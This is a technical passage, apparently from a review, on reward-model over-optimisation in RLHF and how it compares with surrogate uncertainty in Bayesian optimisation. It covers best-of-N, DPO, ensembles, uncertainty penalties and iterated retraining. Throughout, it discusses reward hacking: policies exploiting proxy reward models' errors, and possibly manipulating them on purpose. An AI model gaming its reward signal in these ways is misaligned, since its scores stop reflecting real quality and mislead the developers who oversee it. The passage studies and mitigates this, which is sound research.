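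No surrogate result predicts the weak effect of policy size either. A larger policy proposes different candidates, and the theory allows the peak to move in either direction, depending on how well the reward model judges those candidates. Even the proxy score matches the prediction only roughly. For best-of-N, it bends slightly downwards instead of rising in a straight line with d, and Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for it.

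Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) give a more general account of the shape in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Their main theorem is that, as N increases, the expected true value under best-of-N either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore rise steadily, rise then fall, fall then rise, or fall steadily.

The theorem as stated is too broad. Suppose we rank all responses by proxy score, and the bottom half are bad, those from there to the 99th percentile are good, those from the 99th to the 99.999th are bad, and those above that are good. Best-of-N then returns a good response 49% of the time for N = 1, 92% for N = 5, 1% for N = 500, and almost always for N = 1,000,000. The curve rises, falls, and then rises again. A single peak does follow if the true value rises and then falls as proxy rank increases, which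 is plausible for many reward models but has to be checked for each one.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Many developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the labelled pairs. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the formula in the first section for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], plus a term that is the same for all responses to a prompt and cancels in any comparison. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss for each pair, with y₁ the preferred response and y₂ the rejected one:

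log(1 + exp(−β log[π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)] + β log[π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)])).

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that over-optimisation occurs even without a search over a learned score. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summary beat the one in the dataset. For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With a loose constraint, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

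The reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But the best-of-N formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well. These data therefore confirm the hump but are not enough to distinguish the two formulas.

The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest, trained with IPO, showed little or no over-optimisation. This is compatible with the 2022 experiments, in which policy size had a weak effect but larger reward models did better, because in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model.

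Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to a loss that too many different policies can minimise. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and two labellers disagree about the first two. If the starting policy gives these two equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest for any policy that does the same. That includes a policy that gives them 50% each and one that gives nearly all the probability to the third response, which nobody has judged. Neural-network surrogates are also poorly constrained far from their data. Surrogate theory applies here better than the absence of a reward model would suggest, because a DPO policy can go wrong on unjudged responses without any separate search for them.

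### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments with best-of-N also show the rise and fall. Khalaf and colleagues trained very small reward models on up to 80,000 comparisons, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong, and searched up to 12,600 responses for each of 800 prompts. Some runs showed the same rise and fall, but in others selecting by proxy score lowered the gold score from the start, so it was best not to search at all. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the rise and fall for standard best-of-N before testing a penalty for unfamiliar responses. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that a larger N increasingly selects actions with over-optimistic scores.

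Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 experiment with newer and larger models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter policy generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. They trained proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 80% for √M and 57% for M. This fills a gap left by Gao and colleagues, who had found no clean law for the effect of dataset size.

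The evidence for the exact form is weaker than that figure suggests. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost as well (99.0%), and the square root was clearly better only for the larger proxies. The theory also assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, and they were not quite normal. Finally, the law describes the height of the peak but not how steeply quality falls afterwards, which the coefficient b describes.

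*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) uses language models as reward models, which compare two stories and pick the better one, either at once or after writing out their reasoning. The policies, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, learned creative writing through an online form of DPO, in which the current policy keeps producing new pairs for the reward model to judge. The reward model stays fixed, so its new labels add no information about true value and the loop is not closed.

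A 32-billion-parameter gold model, trained on Reddit votes, gave the policies Elo ratings. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a fine-tuned reasoning judge of the same size rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained with the judge as it was before fine-tuning was at 542. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on held-out stories, and its policy was rated higher for most of the run but lower at the end.

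With the reasoning judge, larger policies peaked earlier in these runs. The two smallest peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. These peaks are measured in training steps, whereas Gao and colleagues compared peaks by KL divergence, so the results don't refute the earlier finding outright. A larger policy may move further per step, although in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments the larger policy moved less. Raychev and colleagues fitted no law to the KL divergence, so the question remains open. With judges that answered immediately, larger policies reached higher ratings and the early peak did not appear.

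Their gold model also fails to detect some flaws. In one of the better-rated set-ups, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line. When a different, much larger model compared the policies trained by the two kinds of judge, it picked the policy that the gold model rated higher in only 42 of 80 cases, about what chance would give.

The measurements don't support Wang and colleagues' claim that the eventual decline is "a structural guarantee". Some runs with the largest models show little or no decline, and several of the 2026 runs were still at or near their best when training ended. A longer search might have made them decline, but nobody has shown that it must.

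All of these policies have 8 billion parameters or fewer, which is small compared with commercial systems. Gao and colleagues expected their laws to break down for policies capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and thought the models of 2022 were not capable enough to do so.

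## How does a surrogate's uncertainty differ from a reward model's?

A Gaussian process surrogate gives a standard deviation σ(x) with every prediction, whereas a standard reward model gives only a score. With a reliable σ, developers could see when a policy had moved to responses the reward model cannot score accurately. But even the Gaussian process's σ is less informative than it looks, because it comes largely from the surrogate's assumptions.

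### What the variance formula contains

The variance at a candidate x is

σ(x)² = k(x, x) − k_xᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k_x,

where the symbols have these meanings:

- k(x, x) is the variance at x before any measurements.
- k_x is the list of covariances between x and each measured point.
- K is the matrix of covariances among the measured points.
- s is the standard deviation of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix.

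The second term is the uncertainty that the measurements remove. The formula does not include the measured values y, which appear only in the prediction, μ(x) = k_xᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y when the prior mean is zero.

Take the squared-exponential covariance function (or kernel) from the first section, with a prior variance of 1, noise of s = 0.1, and measurements at x = 0 and x = 2. The candidate at x = 1 has a covariance of 0.607 with each measured point, and the two points have a covariance of 0.135 with each other. The formula gives

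σ(1)² = 1 − 2 × 0.607² / (1 + 0.01 + 0.135) = 0.36,

so σ is 0.60. Now compare two possible pairs of readings:

| | Readings 0.5 and 0.5 | Readings 3 and −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction at x = 1, fixed kernel | 0.53 | 0 |
| σ at x = 1, fixed kernel | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| σ at x = 1 after refitting the kernel's overall scale | 0.28 | 1.9 |

If the kernel were right, readings as surprising as 3 and −3 would occur about three times in 100,000. They would make anyone suspect the kernel, but σ stays at 0.60 because the kernel is fixed. If the function really varies over half the assumed distance, the correct σ at x = 1 is 0.98, and no pair of readings would move the computed value towards it. With a fixed kernel, σ measures how far a candidate is from the data, assuming the kernel's distance scale is right.

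### Refitted kernels and overconfidence

Most users refit the kernel after each measurement, usually by choosing the settings that make the readings most probable. The readings then affect σ, as the last row of the table shows. Refitting works well for the readings 3 and −3, where it triples σ. It halves σ for the two equal readings, although two matching readings are weak evidence that the function is flat.

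A closed loop tends to produce this second situation. It places many measurements near the best point so far. Li and Luo (2026) argue in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* that the surrogate then understates its errors in the region that determines the next choice. A wrong kernel, a wrong noise level, and repeated refitting to the clustered data can all contribute.

Their remedy is a tempered posterior, which gives each measurement less influence by raising its likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1. For a Gaussian process with normal noise, this amounts to replacing s² with s²/α, so α = 0.5 treats the noise variance as twice as large. They set α from the surrogate's past predictions, each made before the measurement it is compared with:

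α = √[(average σ² + s²) / (average σ² + average squared error)], or 1 if this is larger.

If the average σ² is 0.04, s² is 0.01, and the average squared error is 0.16, then α is 0.5. This rule uses evidence of surprise, which the variance formula leaves out. It is also cautious with a perfectly calibrated surrogate. With the same σ and s, such a surrogate would have an average squared error of 0.05, and the rule would still set α at 0.75. α approaches 1 only as σ shrinks.

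Li and Luo tested the method on 61 standard problems and on a search for a strongly magnetic alloy of iron, gallium and palladium. They used three acquisition functions on the standard problems and added three more for the alloy search. Of the first three, probability of improvement does not depend on the size of an improvement, expected improvement averages the size, and expected squared improvement averages its square. Expected squared improvement favours uncertain candidates the most of the three.

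| Acquisition function | Problems on which tempering won, out of 61 | Best alloy after 30 rounds, ordinary | Best alloy after 30 rounds, tempered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of improvement | 38 | 5.39 | 6.26 |
| Expected improvement | 33 | 6.21 | 7.26 |
| Expected squared improvement | 22 | 7.44 | 6.77 |

The alloy figures are voltages from a magnetic sensor, averaged over ten runs. Only the first row's advantage on the 61 problems was statistically significant at the 5% level. Li and Luo's theorems favour tempering for all three functions, but they give upper bounds on the regret, and the last row shows the opposite pattern. The best alloy result came from expected squared improvement without tempering. This suggests tempering helps mainly by supplying exploration that the acquisition function lacks.

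It helps much less when the kernel is too smooth. In the two-point example, even α = 0.1 raises σ at x = 1 only from 0.60 to 0.64, but the correct value for the faster-varying function is 0.98.

### Does better calibration improve the search?

A surrogate is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens, so that about 80% of true values fall within its 80% intervals. In *On the Role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization*, Foldager, Jordahn and colleagues (2023) examined whether calibration improves optimisation results. They ran five surrogates (a Gaussian process, a random forest, an ensemble of ten neural networks, and two Bayesian neural networks) on 128 artificial problems and six machine-learning tuning tasks. Each run had 10 random measurements followed by 90 chosen ones.

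Surrogates with worse calibration had more regret, with a correlation of 0.28 on the artificial problems and 0.42 on the tuning tasks. But most of this correlation came from differences between types of surrogate, since the Bayesian neural networks were badly calibrated and bad at finding good points. After controlling for type, the correlations were −0.06 and −0.24. So choosing a better type of surrogate will probably improve both calibration and results, but improving the calibration of a given surrogate may not help.

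They also multiplied every σ by a constant during the loop. All the surrogates were best calibrated with a constant above 1, so they had been overconfident. Yet regret rose quickly for most of them as the constant went above 1, and reducing σ did little harm or even helped.

This need not contradict the case for tempering, because the two interventions change σ in different places. A constant multiplier raises σ most far from the data, where it is already large, and so sends the search there, while tempering mainly affects regions near the data. Foldager and colleagues also used expected improvement for this test, and tempering had only a slight advantage with that function on the 61 problems.

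Recalibrating during the loop failed too. The method learns a correction by predicting each measured point from the others. It raised the total regret of every surrogate, for example from 1.60 to 1.84 for the Gaussian process and from 0.95 to 1.15 for the ensemble. Foldager and colleagues blame the small samples. If a perfect surrogate predicts that half of 25 readings will fall below a certain level, the share that actually does has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Reducing that to one point takes 2,500 readings. A correction fitted to a few dozen readings may therefore correct an error that doesn't exist.

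Moderate miscalibration is tolerable in a closed loop because σ only has to direct measurements to useful places. If σ is wrong, the next measurement still gives the true value. A developer who uses σ to decide which unmeasured responses to trust needs it to be much better calibrated.

### What a reward model offers instead

The Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability for every comparison. A probability of 73% means the model predicts that about 73 of 100 labellers would choose the first response. It doesn't measure confidence in that prediction, because the figure would be the same whether it was based on thousands of similar comparisons or none. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* points out that ordinary training produces a single best estimate of the network's parameters and doesn't show how many other estimates would fit almost as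 well. Developers have to add that information, and there are two main ways to do so.

One is to train an ensemble of reward models and measure how much their scores differ. (Since adding a constant to every score changes nothing in the Bradley-Terry model, the scores need a common zero first.) Disagreement reveals only the errors that the members don't share. Suppose that each member's error has variance v and that any two members' errors have correlation ρ. Then

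- the expected variance among the members' scores is v(1 − ρ), and
- the variance of the error in their average score is v[ρ + (1 − ρ)/M] for M members.

With v = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the members' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.45. The error of a three-member average has a standard deviation of 0.93, about twice as large, and using a hundred members only reduces it to 0.90. Adding members makes the estimate of disagreement more precise but hardly makes the average more accurate.

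The members of a reward-model ensemble are likely to make correlated errors because developers usually start them all from the same pretrained language model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) also tried repeating the pretraining with different random seeds, which takes more compute. Those ensembles were more diverse and generalised better than ones whose members differed only in the final training on preferences. But all the members still shared many of the flaws that the policies learned to exploit, and on those flaws the ensemble was as vulnerable as a single model. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes more generally that different seeds or models don't guarantee different errors on the outputs that a search reaches.

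Ensemble members can also share errors because they are trained on the same data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to score responses containing apologies highly. If apologies were more common among the preferred responses in the training data, every member of an ensemble could learn the same shortcut, and their scores for a needless apology would agree closely.

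### Uncertainty in the last layer

The other approach keeps one network and estimates the uncertainty of its last layer only. Just before the output, a reward model represents a prompt and response as a list of numbers e, called an embedding, and the last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of those numbers. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, define the uncertainty of a score as

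U = b√(eᵀM⁻¹e), with M = λI + the sum of e_i e_iᵀ over all training responses,

where λ is a small positive constant and b sets the overall scale.

This is the Gaussian process formula in another form. If the kernel is the product eᵀe′ of two embeddings and the noise variance is λ, then eᵀM⁻¹e equals σ² divided by λ. The estimate therefore has the same strength and weakness. It is higher for unfamiliar responses. Suppose the embeddings have two components, λ = 1, and 100 training responses all have the embedding (1, 0). Then U is 0.10b for a new response with that embedding and b for one with the embedding (0, 1). But reversing every labeller's choice would leave U unchanged if the embeddings and b stayed fixed. And if the embeddings fail to separate a correct answer from a plausible false one, U is low for both.

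Another problem is that the sum in M counts each response separately, although labellers only compare them. If both responses in every pair contain an apology, the comparisons give no information about the value of apologising, yet the formula treats apologies as familiar. A Laplace approximation avoids this. It estimates the spread of plausible weights from the curvature of the training loss. Each pair contributes p(1 − p)ΔeΔeᵀ to that curvature, where Δe is the difference between the two embeddings and p is the predicted probability that the first response wins. Liu and colleagues give the same expression for the information in a comparison. Two responses with the same embedding contribute nothing, and for a given Δe, an evenly matched pair contributes more than twice as much as one with p = 88%.

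Zhang and colleagues tested their estimate on dialogue and summarisation, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and a 13-billion-parameter gold model. As reinforcement learning continued, U rose along with the gap between the proxy and gold scores. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well, especially on summaries, and using five models didn't fix this. The result is encouraging, but anything that grows steadily during training would correlate somewhat with a growing gap. A harder test would check whether U identifies the overrated responses among those from the same training step. The theorem behind the estimate also assumes an infinitely wide network and leaves an unspecified constant in the error bound, so U can rank responses by risk but can't estimate the size of the error.

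### Errors in the labels

All these methods estimate how well the data determine the labellers' preferences. They can't show whether those preferences are a poor guide to quality. Suppose that 60% of labellers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. The estimate of that percentage has a standard error of about 5 percentage points after 100 comparisons and about half a point after 10,000. More comparisons therefore reduce the uncertainty about what labellers will choose, but the wrong answer still gets the higher score.

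*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a matching result for ensembles. If the members' errors average out to zero, a larger ensemble brings the policy closer to the one the true reward would produce. If the members share a systematic bias, the policy still converges, but to the best policy for the biased reward. Removing this bias requires a different kind of label, such as a judgement from someone who has checked the facts.

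Labellers also differ from one another, and Liu and colleagues warn that treating them as a single person can bias the reward model. Sometimes the right answer isn't clear. If 70% of people want short answers and 30% want long ones, a reward model can estimate the majority's preference very precisely, but its low uncertainty doesn't mean that a short answer suits a particular user. A faulty laboratory instrument would mislead a chemist's surrogate in the same way, but the chemist can test the instrument on a sample of known value, and few such samples exist for helpfulness.

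### Both searches change their own data

The data shift in both Bayesian optimisation and preference-based training, because in both the search decides which candidates come next. Foldager and colleagues measured how this affects the Gaussian process. On the artificial problems, its calibration error over the whole search space was 0.005 when it learned from randomly chosen points and 0.015 when it learned from points that the acquisition functions chose. The loop made the surrogate worse as a general description of the objective, but it cut the total regret from 67 to 18 because the points it chose were the useful ones.

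The difference is in when the labels arrive. Bayesian optimisation updates the surrogate with new labels after every step or batch. In the basic form of preference-based training, the reward model stays frozen through thousands of policy updates, so it scores every new response based on the original comparisons.

Some methods fall between these cases. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* describes Bayesian RLHF, which uses a Laplace approximation for the reward model's last layer to help choose pairs from the current policy's responses. In a language-model experiment, it updated the reward model after every 200 comparisons. After 1,400 comparisons, the reward model predicted 59.7% of unseen preferences correctly, compared with 56.1% when the pairs were chosen at random. In a single longer run with 3,500 comparisons, the best setting reached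 63.5% and random choice 54.9%.

So uncertainty that covers only the last layer can still be useful for choosing what to label, much as an imperfect σ is useful in Bayesian optimisation. The experiment doesn't show whether this uncertainty would prevent over-optimisation, because the researchers measured how well the trained model predicted another reward model's labels, not the quality of the final policy.

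### Retraining on the policy's new outputs

Developers can also repeat the whole process, which researchers call iterated RLHF. In each round, they collect comparisons of the current policy's responses, train a new reward model, and optimise the policy against it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of this with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter gold model stood in for the labellers. Each round used new comparisons for 1,000 instructions, followed by 6,000 steps of PPO.

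In the first round, the gold score collapsed and turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences if each round had restarted from the original policy. The gap between the proxy and gold scores also narrowed each round. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Part of the improvement could come from more data, since a reward model trained on all four rounds had four times as many comparisons. But reward models trained on only the latest round's comparisons also did much better than those from the first round, with the same amount of data. So it mattered that the new comparisons covered the responses the previous search had reached, as we would expect from a closed loop. Pooling all the comparisons worked best.

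Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable option. When each round continued from the previous round's policy instead, the policy failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty suggests one reason. If each round uses the previous policy as its reference, the policy after T rounds gives a response a probability proportional to

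π₀(y|x) · exp([r₁(x, y) + … + r_T(x, y)]/β),

where r₁ to r_T are the successive reward models. Suppose that β = 1 and that the first reward model overrates a bad response by half a point. This multiplies the response's odds against any correctly scored response by 1.6, and the factor remains even if every later reward model is right. If all four make the same mistake, the factor is 7.4. A restart from π₀ leaves only the latest reward model's error. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes the same risk for repeated rounds of direct preference optimisation, where a policy affected by noisy preferences becomes the reference for the next round. In the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, the policy had also lost much of its variety after prolonged training, which left less for later rounds to work with.

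Pooling the data and restarting the search are both standard in Bayesian optimisation, so in this case its practices carried over to reward models. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds did no better than using the latest one, although larger reward models gained more from being combined.

Average scores improved, but the reward models were still inaccurate in places. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, and in every round these moved apart again at high divergences. Each new set of comparisons corrects the reward model on the kind of outputs the last policy produced, and the next 6,000 steps then shift the policy towards different outputs. The experiment shows that retraining reduces extrapolation errors, but it could not have detected a bias in the labels, because the same gold model supplied the labels and judged the results.

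### A trained generator in a closed loop

Oliveira, Steinberg and Bonilla (2025), in *Generative Bayesian Optimization*, approach the middle ground from the other side. They keep the closed loop but replace the surrogate and the acquisition optimiser with a generator, which plays the part of a policy:

1. Train the generator on all the measurements so far, so that it favours designs with high measured usefulness.
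2. Draw a batch of designs from it.
3. Measure every design in the batch.
4. Add the results to the data and repeat.

The first step adapts the loss of direct preference optimisation, turning each pair of measured designs into a comparison in which the more useful design is preferred. A second version uses losses that depend on the size of each measured value, which comparisons discard. Neither version computes a σ, so exploration comes from the randomness of the sampling and from the choice of what counts as useful.

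In one test, the generator had to find ALOHA among the 11.9 million five-letter strings, guided only by each guess's distance from the target. It started from 64 measured strings and proposed eight more in each of ten rounds. It improved fastest with a version of the preference loss that allows for noisy comparisons. On artificial protein-design problems with batches of 128, the generators matched or beat methods that fit a separate surrogate, and the losses that used the measured sizes did best.

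The generators had mixed results on two simulated properties of a real fluorescent protein. They did far better than most of the alternatives at increasing the surface area exposed to the surrounding liquid. They did poorly at making the protein more stable, and two methods that fit a separate surrogate did better. Oliveira and colleagues found that the best methods for stability stayed close to the starting proteins, while exploration helped on the surface-area task.

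These experiments show that a search can make progress by training a generator on comparisons, without estimating uncertainty, if measurements keep correcting it. Oliveira and colleagues could measure every design because each batch held at most 128 of them. A language model's developers can label only a small fraction of the responses the policy produces during training, so most errors go uncorrected at least until the next round of comparisons, which may not include them.

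## Should uncertainty be rewarded or penalised?

A score can either add or subtract an estimate of uncertainty. Bayesian optimisation adds κσ to the prediction, which draws the search towards uncertain candidates. A developer who expects a policy to exploit the reward model would rather subtract it. The right sign depends mostly on whether anyone will measure the chosen candidate before relying on it.

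### The bound for a pessimistic search

Suppose the search picks the candidate x̂ with the highest pessimistic score, μ − κσ. Suppose also that the confidence band holds, so that every true value lies within κσ of its prediction. Then:

1. f(x⋆) ≤ μ(x⋆) + κσ(x⋆), because the band holds at the best candidate x⋆. The right-hand side is x⋆'s pessimistic score plus 2κσ(x⋆).
2. μ(x⋆) − κσ(x⋆) ≤ μ(x̂) − κσ(x̂), because no candidate has a higher pessimistic score than x̂.
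3. μ(x̂) − κσ(x̂) ≤ f(x̂), because the band holds at x̂.

Combining the three lines gives

f(x⋆) − f(x̂) ≤ 2κσ(x⋆).

The loss depends on the uncertainty at the best candidate. For an optimistic search, the bound was 2κσ at the chosen candidate, which tends to have a large σ. That is acceptable if a measurement follows, because measuring an uncertain candidate is informative. If the choice is final, the bound guarantees very little.

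In the first section's example, candidate A had μ = 0.80 and σ = 0.05, and B had μ = 0.60 and σ = 0.20. With κ = 2, their pessimistic scores are 0.70 and 0.20, so the search picks A, and its loss is guaranteed to be at most 0.20. The true values were 0.78 for A and 0.50 for B, so the search loses nothing by picking A.

Now suppose B is really worth 0.95. The pessimistic search still picks A and loses 0.17, which is tolerable for a single decision. But in a closed loop, measuring A raises its pessimistic score to 0.78, while B's stays at 0.20. The search then picks A in every later round and never measures B. An optimistic search would have measured B first.

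The proof doesn't use the fact that x⋆ is the best candidate, so the same bound holds for any other candidate in its place. A pessimistic search therefore does nearly as well as any candidate that the data cover well, however wrong the model is about the rest. A search on μ alone has the bound κσ(x⋆) + κσ(x̂), which is useful only if the data also cover whatever the search might pick. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) treats this difference as what distinguishes, in theory, a method that resists over-optimisation. The difference matters for language models because developers can collect comparisons of good responses but can't cover every response a policy might produce.

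Barla and colleagues consider two responses with almost equal predicted rewards, and think it more reasonable to choose the one whose prediction is slightly lower but much more certain. If both predictions were posterior means under a correct prior, the response with the higher prediction would have the higher average true reward, however uncertain it was. A penalty for uncertainty improves the average result only when the predictions are not such posterior means, and a trained reward model's predictions usually aren't.

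### The flawed 1% again

With a good σ, a penalty prevents most of the damage in the second section's example, where 1% of candidates were all worth −2 and the model's errors on them had a standard deviation of 3. Suppose there are 100,000 candidates and the model reports a σ for each, with σ equal to zero for the accurate 99%. The search then subtracts 2σ from each candidate's predicted value.

| Score that the search maximises | Chance that the winner is flawed | Average true value of the winner |
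|---|---|---|
| Raw score | almost 100% | −2.0 |
| Penalised, σ reported as 3 | 2% | 4.3 |
| Penalised, σ reported as 1 | 91% | −1.4 |

The best flawed candidate has an average raw score of 7.7. With the correct σ, the penalty of 6 lowers this to 1.7, below the best accurate candidate's 4.4. With σ reported as 1, the penalty is 2, and the flawed candidate usually wins with 5.7. The analyst who knew the make-up of the population, but not which candidates were flawed, got 2.65. The penalty with the correct σ does better because σ shows which candidates are flawed.

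If σ were the same for every candidate, the penalty would not change the ranking. So σ has to be larger where the errors are larger, and by enough to offset the overestimates that the search finds.

Even with a correct σ, a fixed κ stops protecting the search when there are enough candidates. The largest error grows with the number of candidates, and with κ fixed at 2, the best flawed candidate scores as high as the best accurate one at about ten million candidates. For the same reason, κ increases with the number of candidates in the theoretical formula.

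### One formula with two signs

In Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, both signs come from the same expression. They replace the reward model's single score with a probability distribution p over the possible rewards r of a response, and ask which single number should take its place in the usual objective with a KL penalty. There are two answers:

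- optimistic: β log E[exp(r/β)]
- pessimistic: −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

Here E is the average over p, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. If p is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the two expressions are exactly μ + σ²/(2β) and μ − σ²/(2β).

The optimistic version comes from treating the choice of a response as a problem of inference. Suppose a response with reward r counts as "optimal" with probability exp(r/β), with rewards shifted so that the highest possible one is zero. The developer doesn't know r, so she averages this probability over p. Bayes' rule, with the starting policy π₀ as the prior, then gives each response a probability proportional to π₀ · E[exp(r/β)]. The best policy for a known reward is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β), so the uncertain reward acts like a known reward of β log E[exp(r/β)]. (A normal distribution has no highest value, so in that case the derivation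 is informal.)

The pessimistic version introduces an opponent who replaces p with a less favourable distribution Q but pays β · KL(Q ‖ p) for doing so. When p is normal, the opponent's best move is to lower the mean by σ²/β. By the formula for the divergence between two normal distributions with equal spread, this costs σ²/(2β). The developer is left with

μ − σ²/β + σ²/(2β) = μ − σ²/(2β).

Neither derivation accounts for whether a measurement will follow, so the formula can't determine which sign to use. It does suggest how large the adjustment should be. A term of σ²/(2β) equals κσ with κ = σ/(2β), so the effective κ grows with the uncertainty. At β = 0.1, it is 0.25 for σ = 0.05 and 3 for σ = 0.6. The adjustment also grows as β falls, which makes sense because a policy with a weak KL penalty moves further. But the adjustment depends on the KL penalty only because the same β limits both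 the policy and the opponent. Hahami and colleagues use one value for simplicity and acknowledge that the two could differ.

Three common ways of combining an ensemble of reward models follow from the pessimistic version. Suppose four of five reward models score a response at 1 and the fifth scores it at −1. The average is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64. Giving each model equal weight in p, the formula yields:

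| β | Exact pessimistic reward | Average minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

As β grows, the exact value approaches the average, because the penalty for changing p becomes too large for the opponent to change it much. As β shrinks, the exact value approaches the lowest score, −1, because the opponent can put all the weight on the model that gives that score. Subtracting a multiple of the variance is exact if the distribution is normal, but at β = 0.1 it gives a value below all five models' scores, which no weighting of the models could produce.

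Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles. With five members, the estimated variance typically has a relative error of about 71%, and finer details of the distribution are even harder to estimate. Their result is theoretical, and any error in p carries over into it. If all five models overrate a response by the same amount, every row of the table is too high by that amount.

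### Ensemble penalties in practice

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) had already compared these three rules. The researchers copied the set-up of Gao and colleagues with open models, using a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, a gold model with 7 billion, and ensembles of five proxy reward models. Each ensemble's members learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial output layer and the order of the examples. In half the experiments, the researchers mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between human labellers.

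Best-of-N searches of up to 12,500 responses showed no over-optimisation when the score was the minimum across an ensemble of reward models or included a penalty for variance between them. Averaging the ensemble's rewards also prevented over-optimisation with clean labels, but not with noisy ones. This fits the theory, since averaging does not penalise disagreement and one badly mistaken member can still raise the score. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

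Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a KL penalty twenty times as large, which clearly lowered the final score. This is plausibly because the ensemble lowers the scores of responses on which its members disagree, while the KL penalty limits how far the policy can move towards responses that they all overrate.

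An ensemble penalty can't catch the shared flaws described in the previous section. As Hahami and colleagues point out, *Helping or Herding?* by Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the minimum can do worse than averaging when an ensemble is small or its members are too alike. In the earlier example with correlated errors, the members' disagreement was only about half the size of the real error, so a penalty with κ = 2 covers only about one standard deviation of that error. This is similar to the case where σ was reported too low for the flawed 1%.

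Barla and colleagues try to make the members more independent. Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains one policy on each part with a modified form of direct preference optimisation. To answer a prompt, it gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any member gives it, after a correction that puts the members on a common scale. Leaving that correction aside, suppose two members give three responses these probabilities:

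| Response | First member | Second member | Lower of the two | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| B | 10% | 35% | 10% | 13% |
| C | 30% | 10% | 10% | 13% |

B and C each get a high probability from only one member, and they lose most of it. Calculating the last column would normally require a sum over every possible response, which is impossible for a language model. PEPO avoids the sum by drawing a response from one member and accepting it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member gives that response, divided by the probability from the member it was drawn from. When the members disagree, PEPO rejects more draws and takes longer to answer.

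Barla and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting that treats every response as a separate item, this method needs good data only for the policy it is compared with. They also report consistent improvements over ordinary direct preference optimisation with models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. Separate data makes the effects of chance in the labels independent, but it can't remove errors that come from the shared pretrained model or from a bias in every part of the data.

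### Penalising unfamiliar responses

*From Curiosity to Caution* tests a penalty that needs only one reward model. A second, smaller network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses. Its prediction error is low for responses like those in its training data and high for unusual ones, so the error can measure unfamiliarity. The search then picks the response with the highest reward minus a multiple of this error. Reinforcement learning researchers had used the same kind of error as a bonus, to steer a system towards situations it had not seen.

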